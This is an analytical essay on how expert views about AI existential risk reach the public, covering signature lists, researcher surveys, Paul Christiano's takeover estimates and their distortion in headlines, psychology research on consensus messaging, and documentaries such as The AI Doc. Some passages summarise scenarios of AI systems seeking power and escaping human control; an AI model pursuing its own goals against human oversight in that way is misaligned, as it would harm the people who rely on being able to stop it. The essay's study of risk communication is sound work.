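A list of signatories gives, at best, a minimum for the number of experts who hold a view, not the share of the field who hold it. The extinction statement had 350 signatories at its release. The largest survey of AI researchers went out to about 20,000 people, so even if every signatory were a researcher, they would amount to less than 2% of that group. The rest didn't necessarily disagree, since the organisers probably never contacted most of them and many people don't sign statements. The same 350 names could have come from a field where nearly everyone was worried or from one where hardly anyone was.

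Campaigners could reply that they don't need a majority. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from a species-threatening technology. By that standard, a warning from some of a field's leading scientists is reason enough to take the danger seriously, even if other leading scientists disagree, and the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to dismiss it.

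This is a good argument for investigating the risk but a weaker one for any specific remedy, because a ban also has drawbacks. It also does not justify writing "experts agree". Price considers the objection that the principle would forbid almost anything if somebody imagined a large enough disaster, and answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are "very far from tiny". But those probabilities are mostly experts' estimates, so it still matters which experts gave them and how many others gave lower ones.

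### Surveys and panels

A survey records how many people were asked and how many answered. AI Impacts, a research organisation, sent its 2023 survey to 20,000 people, and 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of them put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", at 5% or more. News reports said that researchers thought there was a 5% chance, although the other half had given a lower figure. The answers are also three years old, which is a long time in this field.

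About 14% of those invited responded. If worried researchers were more willing to spend time on the questions, the median is too high. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored the invitation, suspected that the survey favoured junior people who get less email. Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose participants might well have answered differently.

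Other critics disliked the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading them, partly because some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Some researchers also suspected bias because AI Impacts had received money from organisations that campaign on existential risk. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that at least one survey should ask AI researchers whether they think the risk is real, and that the team had widened its sample in response to earlier complaints.

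These are reasons to expect some bias, but they don't show how much. A signature list has most of the same problems in a worse form, since everyone on it chose to sign and the campaigners wrote the text. Dietterich, who had turned down a survey, later signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*.

Publishing a panel of experts is a relatively easy way to show readers the disagreement that a signature list leaves out. For *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), an editor put that question to five experts, and three said no. The result doesn't show that 60% of experts would say no. Even if the editor had picked the five at random from a field where 70% say yes, there would be about a one in six chance of getting three or more noes. A yes-or-no question also groups together people with different views, since someone who puts the risk at 5% could reasonably give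 either answer.

### Paul Christiano in Toronto

An accurate quotation can still mislead. On 9 November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, opened that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the beginning of his talk at length. Christiano saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals when people can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die in the process. If development continued as fast as possible, he put the risk at "something like a coin flip". He hoped governments would slow development, but considered the risk exceptionally high even if they did.

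Wells's subheading that AI "will probably kill most of us" is a stronger claim than any remark Wells quotes from that lecture. The nearest is Christiano's comment that for most people in the room, an AI accident was the most likely cause of death. A cause can be the most likely one at 25%, as long as every other cause is less likely.

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) includes the sentence about three years but omits the definition and the coin flip. It also describes Christiano as formerly of OpenAI without mentioning that he had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Nichols (2026) put that role in the headline, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*. Readers need to know about such a connection, though they may disagree about which way it would bias someone. After company heads issued their own warnings in September, the director of the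 digital rights group Fight for the Future advised people to distrust the speakers but still heed the danger (*Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously*, 2026).

A week after the lecture, Christiano gave more numbers in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In the published transcript, Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he describes the risk of takeover over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went full speed ahead without precautions. He was giving an order of magnitude, but it became "about 10%" in the headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The headline's mention of the board might also suggest an official view, though the article makes clear that he was speaking as a private citizen. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near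 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) keeps a condition in the headline, but a milder one, since labs failing to take "proactive steps" is not quite the same as development continuing at maximum speed.

None of these figures is a prediction that a takeover will happen. If there hasn't been one by November 2029, that won't refute a 50% estimate, and the estimate won't apply at all if governments slow development before then. Sceptics will probably still list it as a failed prediction, partly because people have repeated it without that condition.

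Numbers from different speakers are also hard to compare. Snoswell and colleagues attribute an estimate of 10–20% to Hinton, and an editor could cut him together with Christiano and Hubinger so that all three seem to agree on about 10%. The table's last column spreads each estimate evenly over the period it covers, which is unrealistic but makes the figures comparable.

| Speaker | Estimate | Outcome | Period | Implied risk per year |
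|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | Three decades | 0.3–0.7% |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | A decade | Over 1% |
| Paul Christiano | Around 10% | AI takeover, which some or most people might survive | One year | Around 10% |

### Axios and Dario Amodei

On 25 November 2026 the news site Axios published Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Mills also cited past remarks by Amodei about giving AI life-critical decisions. The page's headline was about a clash over "surrendering human free will".

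Amodei replied on X the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will, and arguing that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it carry out tasks. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) lists his examples of tasks as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He thought more autonomy in such tasks would often be desirable and save lives. Axios stood by its report.

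The two sides were partly arguing about different claims, because "free will", "human agency" and "decision-making power" mean different things. Handing over some decision-making power is a much more ordinary proposal than surrendering free will. Amodei denied the strongest version of the claim. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) points out that he did not address his earlier remarks, so his reply doesn't settle whether Mills had represented them fairly. The line between governing and doing tasks is also not always clear. An AI system that decides which patient gets a donated kidney is carrying out a task, but the patients might reasonably feel governed by it.

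Every side had commercial interests. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and the executives Axios set against it, Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang, work for competitors. A compiler could quote one sentence from this exchange accurately and still make Amodei look like either an advocate of machine rule or a defender of democracy. A fair compiler would print the earlier remarks in full with their dates, followed by the reply, and keep the employees' opinions separate from Amodei's.

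### What a checkable entry contains

For a reader to check a quotation, the entry needs the full sentence with any conditions, the date, a link to the original, the speaker's role at the time and any later change of view. For Christiano's remark, that would mean something like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Words | The whole sentence about three years, the definition of a takeover, and the coin-flip estimate with its condition |
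| Date and occasion | 9 November 2026, first of three Hinton Lectures, Toronto |
| Source | A recording with the time of the remark, or else the long quotation in Wells |
| Role | Head of the Alignment Research Center; recently appointed to the OpenAI Foundation board |
| Other statements | September 2026: "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon. 16 November 2026: nearer 10% than 1% over the next year, speaking as a private citizen |

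The September wording comes from Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. It's unclear whether the change from "meaningful" in September to "high" in November reflects a change of mind, since the speaker was talking about different periods and may have attached similar numbers to both words. An entry that includes both quotations at least lets readers consider the question.

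Signatories' roles also go out of date. The Center for AI Safety still listed Mustafa Suleyman as chief executive of Inflection AI long after he had moved to Microsoft. Keeping the title a person had when signing is sensible, because they signed in that role, but without a date beside the name an old title looks like a mistake.

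## What expert agreement and disagreement do to public belief

Few readers will check quotations carefully. Most will come away with a rough impression, perhaps that many experts are worried about AI, and any effect a compiled statement has on their beliefs must come through that impression. Psychologists have studied this process mainly on climate change, where nearly all experts agree. AI is a harder case because its experts are more divided.

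### The gateway belief model

The usual account of how expert agreement persuades people is the gateway belief model, which the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues developed for climate change. It describes a chain of effects:

1. A consensus message tells people what share of experts agree, and they revise their own estimate of that share.
2. The new estimate changes what they believe about the issue itself.
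3. They become more worried about it.
4. Belief and worry together make them more willing to support public action.

People's estimate of expert agreement is the "gateway" to their other beliefs and attitudes about an issue. *The gateway (mis)belief model* explains that people are generally thought to rely on a mental shortcut, "consensus implies correctness", rather than study the evidence. This is often sensible. Someone who cannot judge whether an AI system might escape human control can still reason that, if nearly everyone who builds such systems thought it might, they would probably be right.

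In the original experiment, according to Scientific American's *How to Combat Distrust of Science*, people who read that climate scientists agree raised their estimate of the agreement by about 13% on average. Those whose estimates rose also tended to change their other beliefs about climate change. Both changes can happen only if people underestimate the agreement to begin with.

### How much reaches policy support

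Telling people that scientists agree on a claim raises their estimate of that agreement much more than it raises their own belief in the claim. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022), the best summary of the evidence, combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single consensus message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but their belief in the scientific claim by only 0.12. Results for climate change and modified food were very similar, and there were too few vaccination experiments to draw conclusions.

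*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 10,527 people to one of two consensus messages or a control message. Beforehand, 72% of participants underestimated the agreement, and the average estimate across the whole sample was 12 points too low. The table gives the effects of the simpler message, that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The last column converts each effect into a ranking, where 50% means no effect, assuming that answers follow a bell curve.

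| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) | Share of the control group below the average message reader |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 (0.41 to 0.52) | 68% |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15) | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.12) | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.10) | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.08) | 51% |

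Većkalov and colleagues' main analysis found moderate evidence for the effect on worry and weak evidence against any effect on support for action. The participants were not typical of their countries, since 68% had a degree and 82% lived in urban areas. The study also used just one short message. Repetition might increase the effect, although Većkalov and colleagues expect diminishing returns as people's estimates become more accurate.

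Telling people what experts think does sometimes change what they do. *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* cites a large field study in the Czech Republic in which telling people how widely doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines increased vaccination. But these people were making a decision about their own health, and many presumably had a doctor they trusted. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, however, reports that consensus messages raised estimates of agreement by around 10 percentage points without detectably increasing support for vaccination.

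Researchers also disagree about what counts as evidence for the later steps. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, Kerr and Wilson (2018) gave some psychology students in New Zealand the 97% message. These students' belief in human-caused climate change averaged 5.47 on a seven-point scale, effectively the same as the control group's 5.44. Kerr and Wilson then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a message's effect passes through an intermediate step. They estimated that the message had raised belief by 0.16 points through the students' higher estimates of agreement, and took this as support for the model.

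The argument is reasonable, because mediation analysis can pick up effects that a simple comparison misses, and these students accepted climate change so widely that their belief had little room to rise. But chance decided only who saw the message, not how far each student then revised their estimate. Students who trust scientists may both revise more and believe more, even if neither causes the other. For a campaigner choosing what to publish, the simple comparison matters more.

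### What people infer about the experts

Agreement can also change what people think of the experts. If 97% of the experts in a field agree, they may be good at finding the truth, or they may share a bias. *Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 2,545 Americans, who were asked to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans cause climate change. At each level, participants rated how strongly they believed this themselves, and how skilled and how biased they thought the scientists on each side were.

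Among the 847 people who received no other information, belief rose by 0.24 points on a 100-point scale for each extra percentage point of agreement. Going from 50% to 99% agreement would add about 12 points. When agreement was higher, people thought scientists in the majority were more skilled, but also more biased. Orchinik and colleagues estimate that changes in perceived credibility, especially skill, accounted for up to about 40% of the total effect on belief. This share is uncertain because it was 45% in the detailed results for the main sample, 40% in another and 9% in a third.

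About a quarter of participants believed less in climate change as expert agreement rose. The averages probably also include a demand effect, since the same people answered at all five levels of agreement and could easily see what the researchers were varying.

A separate group also read a paragraph on the long history of climate science, which raised belief by a further 2.4 points. A list of AI experts might persuade more people if it explained what the signatories know and how they learned it. Without that explanation, a reader could take agreement among AI executives as a sign of inside knowledge or shared commercial interest.

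### When experts only partly agree

Existential risk from AI has no equivalent of the 97% figure. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Experts also disagree about which AI risks are most pressing. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from a list of 24, the three risks that most concerned them over the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 27% of the experts, followed by the concentration of power, picked by 24%. If the experts had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk.

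Telling people that fewer experts agree does not necessarily lower their belief. Kerr and Wilson told another group of students that 63% of climate scientists agreed. The students lowered their estimates from 79% to 67%, but their belief in climate change was the same as in the control group. This is only mildly reassuring, since the 97% message hadn't changed belief either. On the safety of genetically modified food, the 97% message raised students' average estimate from 57% to 87% and their belief by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Students who read the 63% figure for modified food barely changed their answers, because they had already guessed 64%.

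The effect of an expert estimate depends on what people expected, and it's quite possible that telling the public what a typical AI researcher thinks would make them less worried. In an earlier survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, the median American put the probability of human extinction from AI at 15%, well above the 5% median in AI Impacts' survey of researchers. The questions were different, so the gap may not be real.

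Joint statements avoid this problem by not giving a percentage, but this may make them less persuasive. In experiments on climate change reported in *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* (Myers, Maibach and colleagues, 2015), people gave higher estimates of agreement after a message with a number than after one without. That number was very high, though, so a lower one might not have the same effect.

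### Nuclear power as a test case

Nuclear power is a closer parallel to AI, because a clear but far from unanimous majority of scientists favour expanding it. In a 2026 experiment, about 1,630 Americans on Mechanical Turk guessed what share of one randomly assigned group (scientists, their own political party or the opposing party) supported expansion. They then saw the actual figure (65% for scientists) for five seconds and guessed again.

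Estimates rose by 6.7 points on average across all groups. The rise was about 9 points larger among people who read about scientists than among those who read about political parties, which implies rises of roughly 12 and 3 points, respectively.

The experiment isn't good evidence that the message either improved or worsened attitudes. In the researchers' mediation analysis, larger upward revisions went with less favourable attitudes to nuclear power and less trust in scientists. They suggest that people may feel bad when they discover how wrong they were. However, another of their tests found that upward revisions went with *more* favourable attitudes. There was also no control group without a message, and the researchers measured attitudes only afterwards. The people who revised upwards the most must have started with low estimates, and may well have disliked nuclear power before they saw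 the message.

Nor did the researchers measure support for any policy, but the climate results allow a rough guess. The 6.7-point rise is about 0.3 standard deviations, going by how much people's revisions varied. In the 27-country study, the effect on policy support was about one twenty-fifth of the effect on estimates (0.02 ÷ 0.47). If that ratio held for nuclear power,

*effect on policy support ≈ 0.3 × 0.04 ≈ 0.01 standard deviations*

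On a seven-point scale with the same spread as the study's attitude scores, this is equivalent to one or two people in a hundred moving up one step while everyone else stays the same. Using the 12-point rise for scientists instead gives about three people in a hundred. The climate estimate is imprecise, so the true ratio could be zero or about four times as large. Even if it were four times as large, a campaign would have to reach a great many people for the difference to be noticeable.

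### Telling people that experts disagree

Reviews of the evidence suggest that including dissenters in a compilation of expert statements would weaken its message, but not by much. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 71 studies with nearly 63,000 participants. Reporting disagreement or conflicting evidence made people's attitudes less favourable by 0.12 standard deviations, without affecting credibility. Admitting gaps in scientific knowledge slightly raised credibility, by 0.09, and had no significant effect on attitudes. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020), which covered 48 experiments, also found that most of the negative effects came from disagreement among scientists rather than other kinds of uncertainty.

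Someone compiling expert statements about AI could truthfully say that nobody knows how to calculate the risk, and saying so would probably do little harm. Leaving out the experts' disagreement would mislead people, who are likely to hear about it anyway.

*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* reports that a consensus message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement on climate change by 19.7 points when they saw nothing else, but by only 0.5 points when a misleading counter-message followed. Warning people about the misinformation in advance preserved about a third of the original gain, and a more detailed warning preserved about two thirds.

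AI campaigners cannot simply copy this technique, because the counter-message in the experiment was false, whereas LeCun and other sceptics are experts who disagree. To warn people fairly, campaigners would have to say that some experts reject the claim and explain why, which is largely what the compiler of expert statements had hoped to avoid.

Većkalov and colleagues' results for their other message are another reason not to expect much from a majority short of consensus. This message added that 88% of surveyed climate experts consider climate change a crisis. People became more confident in their estimates of the agreement, but no more worried or supportive of action than those who read the 97% figure alone. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that 88% may be too low to convince people, though most participants had already guessed the figure about right, so they had little to learn from the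 message.

### Why some Americans rejected the extinction statement

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to see a joint statement about AI, or to see the same statement with or without the signatories' names. The most direct evidence so far comes from surveys about the 2023 extinction statement. In Rethink Priorities' first survey on it, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

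The organisation then asked a new sample of 1,101 people on the survey platform Prolific to explain their answers. It sorted the comments from the 342 who disagreed into categories, and a comment could fall into more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
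| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |
| AI has no physical body | Under 1% (two people) |

The most common objection was about priorities, and many people cited climate change, which the statement does not mention. The statement is open to this objection because it compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Someone might reject the comparison and still want governments to regulate AI. More signatures would probably do little to persuade people who object on these grounds, because AI experts have no special authority on whether AI matters more than climate change.

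Among those who disagreed, 43% of the younger half gave this reason, compared with 28% of the older half. Rethink Priorities had not planned that comparison, so it needs to be tested again. Few people dismissed the idea as science fiction, which is a little surprising because campaigners often worry about sounding like a film.

None of the categories is about distrust of experts, but people were judging a sentence rather than a list of names. They also may not know their real reasons. A person who finds the subject silly might write "climate change is more urgent" because it sounds more reasonable.

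Agreement with the statement is also a fairly insensitive measure of concern. At the Harvard event, Kestin and Soares found that agreement rose only from 93% to 96%, even though a third of the audience raised their estimate of the risk. Agreeing requires so little concern that people can become considerably more worried without changing their answer.

### Expert testimony or a demonstration

Communicators can tell the public that experts agree or show how the experts reached their conclusion. *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust* (Kim, 2025) compared the two approaches in an experiment with 1,435 Americans, using the topic of flooding in Miami caused by climate change. The experiment involved AI only in that half of the climate articles named ChatGPT as their author, which did not significantly affect how far people accepted the message.

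Both versions opened and closed with the same predictions, including near-daily flooding by the end of the century. The testimony version cited NASA and other scientific bodies and quoted scientists on how strongly the field agreed. The demonstration version explained why seas are rising, how tide gauges and satellites measure them, and how scientists use climate models to make forecasts. A control group read about Nobel Prize winners.

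People who read either climate article accepted its claims more than the control group did, by 0.81 points on a seven-point scale. The demonstration article increased acceptance by 0.20 points more than the testimony article. This advantage was 0.31 points among people with low trust in scientists and roughly zero among those with high trust. As with consensus messages, the effect on support for climate policies was weaker. Together, the articles raised it by a statistically insignificant 0.11 points over the control group, and demonstration did not significantly outperform testimony.

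The result makes sense, since a reader who distrusts scientists has little reason to care how many of them agree but can still follow an explanation of a tide gauge. It is harder to apply to existential risk from AI. Nobody can directly measure how close such a catastrophe is, so a demonstration would have to rely on laboratory tests, past incidents and arguments about what more capable systems might do. Sceptical readers could accept all the evidence from tests and incidents and still reject the arguments about future systems.

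### Reactance and partisanship

Some researchers object that consensus messages can annoy people. Landrum and Slater point out that "97% of scientists agree" contains an implicit instruction to believe what the scientists believe, and that such instructions can backfire. Psychologists call this reactance, or resistance to a message that seems to threaten one's freedom to decide. Kim found some evidence of it. People who read the testimony article scored 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale of statements such as "The news article tried to manipulate me" than people who read the demonstration.

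However, people can resent a message and still be persuaded by it overall. Rode (2022) notes that most studies reporting reactance did not measure the total effect on climate attitudes. Rode therefore went back to an earlier meta-analysis and found little evidence that consensus messages backfire, even if some conservatives resist them. Similarly, readers of Kim's testimony article still accepted the claims about Miami more than the control group did.

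A related worry is that people will accept or reject expert agreement according to their politics, and the evidence on this is mixed. In the nuclear power experiment, the more conservative people were, the less they raised their estimates. In the 27-country study, right-leaning people and those with little trust in climate scientists raised theirs slightly more than others, but they had started lower and had more room to rise. When Većkalov and colleagues compared people with the same starting estimate, those on the left changed theirs more. Political resistance may therefore weaken the effect without reversing it.

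AI has so far been less partisan than climate change. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and describe AI as not yet strongly polarising in advanced democracies. YouGov's recent figures for liberals and conservatives suggest that this may be changing in the United States. The climate experiments tested messages on people whose parties had long since taken sides on climate change. A list of AI signatories drawn mostly from one political camp might encourage voters to take sides on AI too.

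## Feature documentaries about AI

A documentary maker has time to show who the experts are and let them disagree, which the compiler of a signature list cannot do. But a feature film also needs images, and filmmakers can't film a loss of control over AI that hasn't happened, as they can film a flooded street for a documentary about climate change. Most of the footage in documentaries about AI risk is therefore of people talking, and the directors have to find other ways to hold an audience's attention for an hour and a half or more.

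In *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, and Charlie Tyrell communicate AI risk mainly by telling the story of Roher's own anxiety. An "apocaloptimist" is someone who takes the danger seriously but thinks people can still change the outcome.

### How *The AI Doc* works

Roher is about to become a father and is frightened about the world his son will live in. He asks many of his interviewees whether they would have a child now. Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices*, an account of a campus screening, records answers ranging from "now is the best possible time in human history to have a child" to unnerving silences. *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026) describes something between a laugh and a gasp in the Sundance audience when Sam Altman replied that he wasn't scared and was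 expecting a baby in March.

The film's question about having children is clever because it requires no technical knowledge and is harder to dodge than a question about probabilities. But the answers are a poor guide to how dangerous an expert thinks AI is, because people who agree about the danger can still disagree about having children. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks AI may well kill everyone, sides with the film's optimists on this point. He argues that a child's life is worth having even if humanity doesn't survive. In the film, Dario Amodei advises people to do whatever they would have done anyway, which doesn't show how dangerous he thinks AI is.

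Zvi's *Movie Review* goes through the film part by part, starting with those who warn about AI. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade Research, explains that power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable AI would probably seek it whatever it was trying to do, which researchers call instrumental convergence. Such a system could harm people without hating them, just as road builders destroy an ants' nest in their way without hating the ants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, adds that sharing a planet with much smarter beings that want different things is unlikely to go well.

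Zvi doesn't remember anyone using the word "alignment", the field's term for making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Leaving out jargon is sensible in a film for the general public. But newcomers will naturally wonder why the engineers don't just build an AI that cares about people, and the ant analogy doesn't explain this without some account of the alignment problem.

Roher panics, and his wife asks him to find some hope. He turns to optimists such as the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and Guillaume Verdon, who appears under his online name, Beff Jezos. They argue, roughly, that technology has made life better before, that people have always feared it, and that AI will be no different. In this part, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, talks almost entirely about AI's benefits, although her brother Dario, who runs the company, signed the extinction statement.

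The film next turns to critics who distrust both camps, including the linguist Emily Bender and the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru. They and others bring up deepfakes, inequality, lost jobs and the electricity and water that AI uses. The film then moves to the race between companies. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit best known for criticising social media, describes a narrow path between letting AI development go unchecked and shutting it down.

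The company heads appear last. Altman says OpenAI can make AI safe by releasing it in stages, testing it and using its lead over competitors. Dario Amodei wants governments to help companies coordinate, and Demis Hassabis says this coordination would have to be international. Elon Musk agreed to take part but was then too busy, and Mark Zuckerberg declined. After a hopeful montage of babies that seems to be the ending, Roher urges viewers to contact their representatives and push for an international treaty.

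The interviews are ordered as if each group were answering the one before, but most of the optimists do not answer the warnings and may not have known exactly what the others had said. Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, point out that when Roher supposedly moves on to a new group, many of the clips come from interviews the audience has already seen. The story of a man changing his mind as he meets new people is therefore partly a product of the editing, though editors do this all the time and it isn't dishonest in itself.

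Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* describes the film as energetic, full of animation and apparently intended never to bore anyone. Zvi would have used fewer images of weapons and physical destruction. Such images hold attention, but they suit scenarios of war and misuse better than one in which a machine gains control by being useful, because most of that story would look like an ordinary office.

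Reviewers seem to have best remembered a line with no imagery, in which Harris says that some friends who work on AI risk believe their children "won't see high school". Tallerico's (2026) review for RogerEbert.com, *The AI Doc*, is mostly serious but ends with a joke based on this line. The line is very weak evidence, because Harris is repeating the opinion of people he doesn't name and gives neither a probability nor the children's ages. A viewer could easily conclude that AI risk researchers generally share this belief.

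### What the campaign asks for

The Center for Humane Technology, three of whose co-founders are in the film, runs a campaign for people who have just watched it. Its web page, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*, offers a discussion guide, a policy report called *The AI Roadmap* and an invitation to join a "Human Movement". The report and the movement share seven principles:

1. Companies should build AI safely and openly, and test it before release.
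2. They should owe the public a duty of care, with legal liability.
3. AI design should put human well-being first and not mimic people.
4. AI should not automate away meaningful work.
5. Innovation should not come at the expense of rights and freedom, including control over personal data.
6. Countries should agree on limits.
7. Power over AI should be spread more widely.

None of them contains the word "extinction", and even the sixth is about countries using AI to surveil, manipulate and destabilise. A viewer who leaves the cinema afraid that AI will kill everyone will therefore find a programme mostly about immediate harms. This can be defended, because testing and liability might reduce both kinds of danger, and a broad programme attracts more allies. The campaign's partners include the Center for AI Safety, a children's advocacy group, a Buddhist group and the Foundation for Defense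 of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. They would probably struggle to agree on a treaty.

By contrast, Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute published answers to viewers' likely questions, according to Zvi. In them, it insists that the warnings are not hype, that current safety techniques won't work and that countries need a treaty to stop the race. Viewers of the same film can therefore end up with quite different demands, depending on which website they visit afterwards.

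When the film reached Netflix, the campaign also asked people to share it with five others and host screenings. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) gives the aim as "massive public pressure" on culture, law and companies' incentives. Harris described the mechanism more precisely in an October interview, summarised in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026). He thinks companies and countries race because each is afraid of losing to the others, and that they will behave differently once they are more afraid of everyone losing together. This theory is about a few hundred decision-makers, so a mass audience matters to it only if those people watch too, or if frightened voters put political pressure on them.

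Campaigners also can't control what else audiences hear at a screening. Dartmouth College showed the film on 28 May 2026 and followed it with a panel of professors. The panellists agreed that the film had brought diverse voices together but also amplified the kind of hype and anxiety that helps AI companies win investment and contracts. Students were then encouraged to build relationships with real people.

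### From Sundance to Netflix

*The AI Doc* premiered at the Sundance Film Festival on 27 January 2026, and Focus Features released it in US cinemas on 27 March. According to the box-office tracking site The Numbers (2026), it opened in 786 cinemas and took $646,020 in its first weekend. Takings fell 62% in the second week, and the total after two weeks was $1,271,825.

If tickets cost about $12 on average, roughly 106,000 people saw the film in a US cinema, or about one American in 3,000. On the opening weekend, each cinema sold around 23 tickets a day. In minutes watched, the comparison with YouTube is unflattering:

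*106,000 tickets × 104 minutes ≈ 11 million minutes*

Under Abramovitch and Chen's assumptions, a 40-minute YouTube video would match that with about 850,000 views. This calculation understates the release's value, because cinema audiences presumably watch more closely and a cinema release brings reviews and interviews that a YouTube video rarely gets. The audience was still small for a film made by such well-known people.

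Most of the film's viewers have probably watched at home. It went on sale for home viewing on 14 April, later reached the streaming service Peacock, and arrived on Netflix on 15 September. The Center for Humane Technology announced that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it conveniently, but that figure refers to subscriptions, not viewers.

There seem to be no public viewing figures for *The AI Doc* on Peacock or Netflix, but Netflix's weekly chart puts an upper limit on its views there. Netflix calculates views by dividing the total hours people spend on a title by its running time. The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026) reproduces the chart for 14–20 September, in which the tenth English-language film, *Shrek*, had 2.2 million views. *The AI Doc* was not on that chart or the following week's, in which The Futon Critic reported 2.5 million views for the tenth film. *The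 AI Doc* therefore had at most about 4.7 million views in its first two weeks on Netflix.

The real number could be close to that upper limit or a small fraction of it. The chart is global, and Netflix shows visitors in some countries a notice that *The AI Doc* (2026) is unavailable to them, which makes it harder for the film to reach the top ten. One view may also represent a family watching together, or two people who each stopped halfway. Even 5% of the upper limit would be twice the American cinema audience, though, so nobody can say much about the film's total reach without figures that only the streaming companies have.

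### Three films with other premises

Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine* (2026) premiered at Sundance one day before *The AI Doc* and had a similar starting point. OpenAI had invited Veatch and other artists to try its video generator, Sora. Veatch was horrified by the racist and sexist output and by how little the company seemed to care. She turned to archives and academics, interviewing about three dozen experts from many fields, whereas Roher made a film about being worried.

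Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine* is a 110-minute essay film that traces AI back through the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name, to nineteenth-century statistics and the eugenics movement, which wanted to breed better humans. It also covers the environmental damage caused by present AI systems and the poor treatment of the workers behind them. Adams (2026), in *"Ghost in the Machine" Is a Documentary*, calls the film an urgent technological horror story.

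Veatch has a practical advantage over directors who film predictions, because she can film archives and working conditions that already exist. Her inference from history is weaker. Some founders of statistics believed in eugenics, which is a good reason to look for similar assumptions in a system that ranks people, but it doesn't show that the system has them. Evidence of present harm therefore has to be judged separately from the history. The history also has no bearing on whether a future AI could escape control.

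*Ghost in the Machine* is free to watch on the YouTube channel of PBS, the American public broadcaster. The film's website invites people to host screenings and join a book club. These activities encourage study more than lobbying, which fits the makers' view that the public has accepted the industry's vocabulary too easily. The site's address and description even include the words "not AI".

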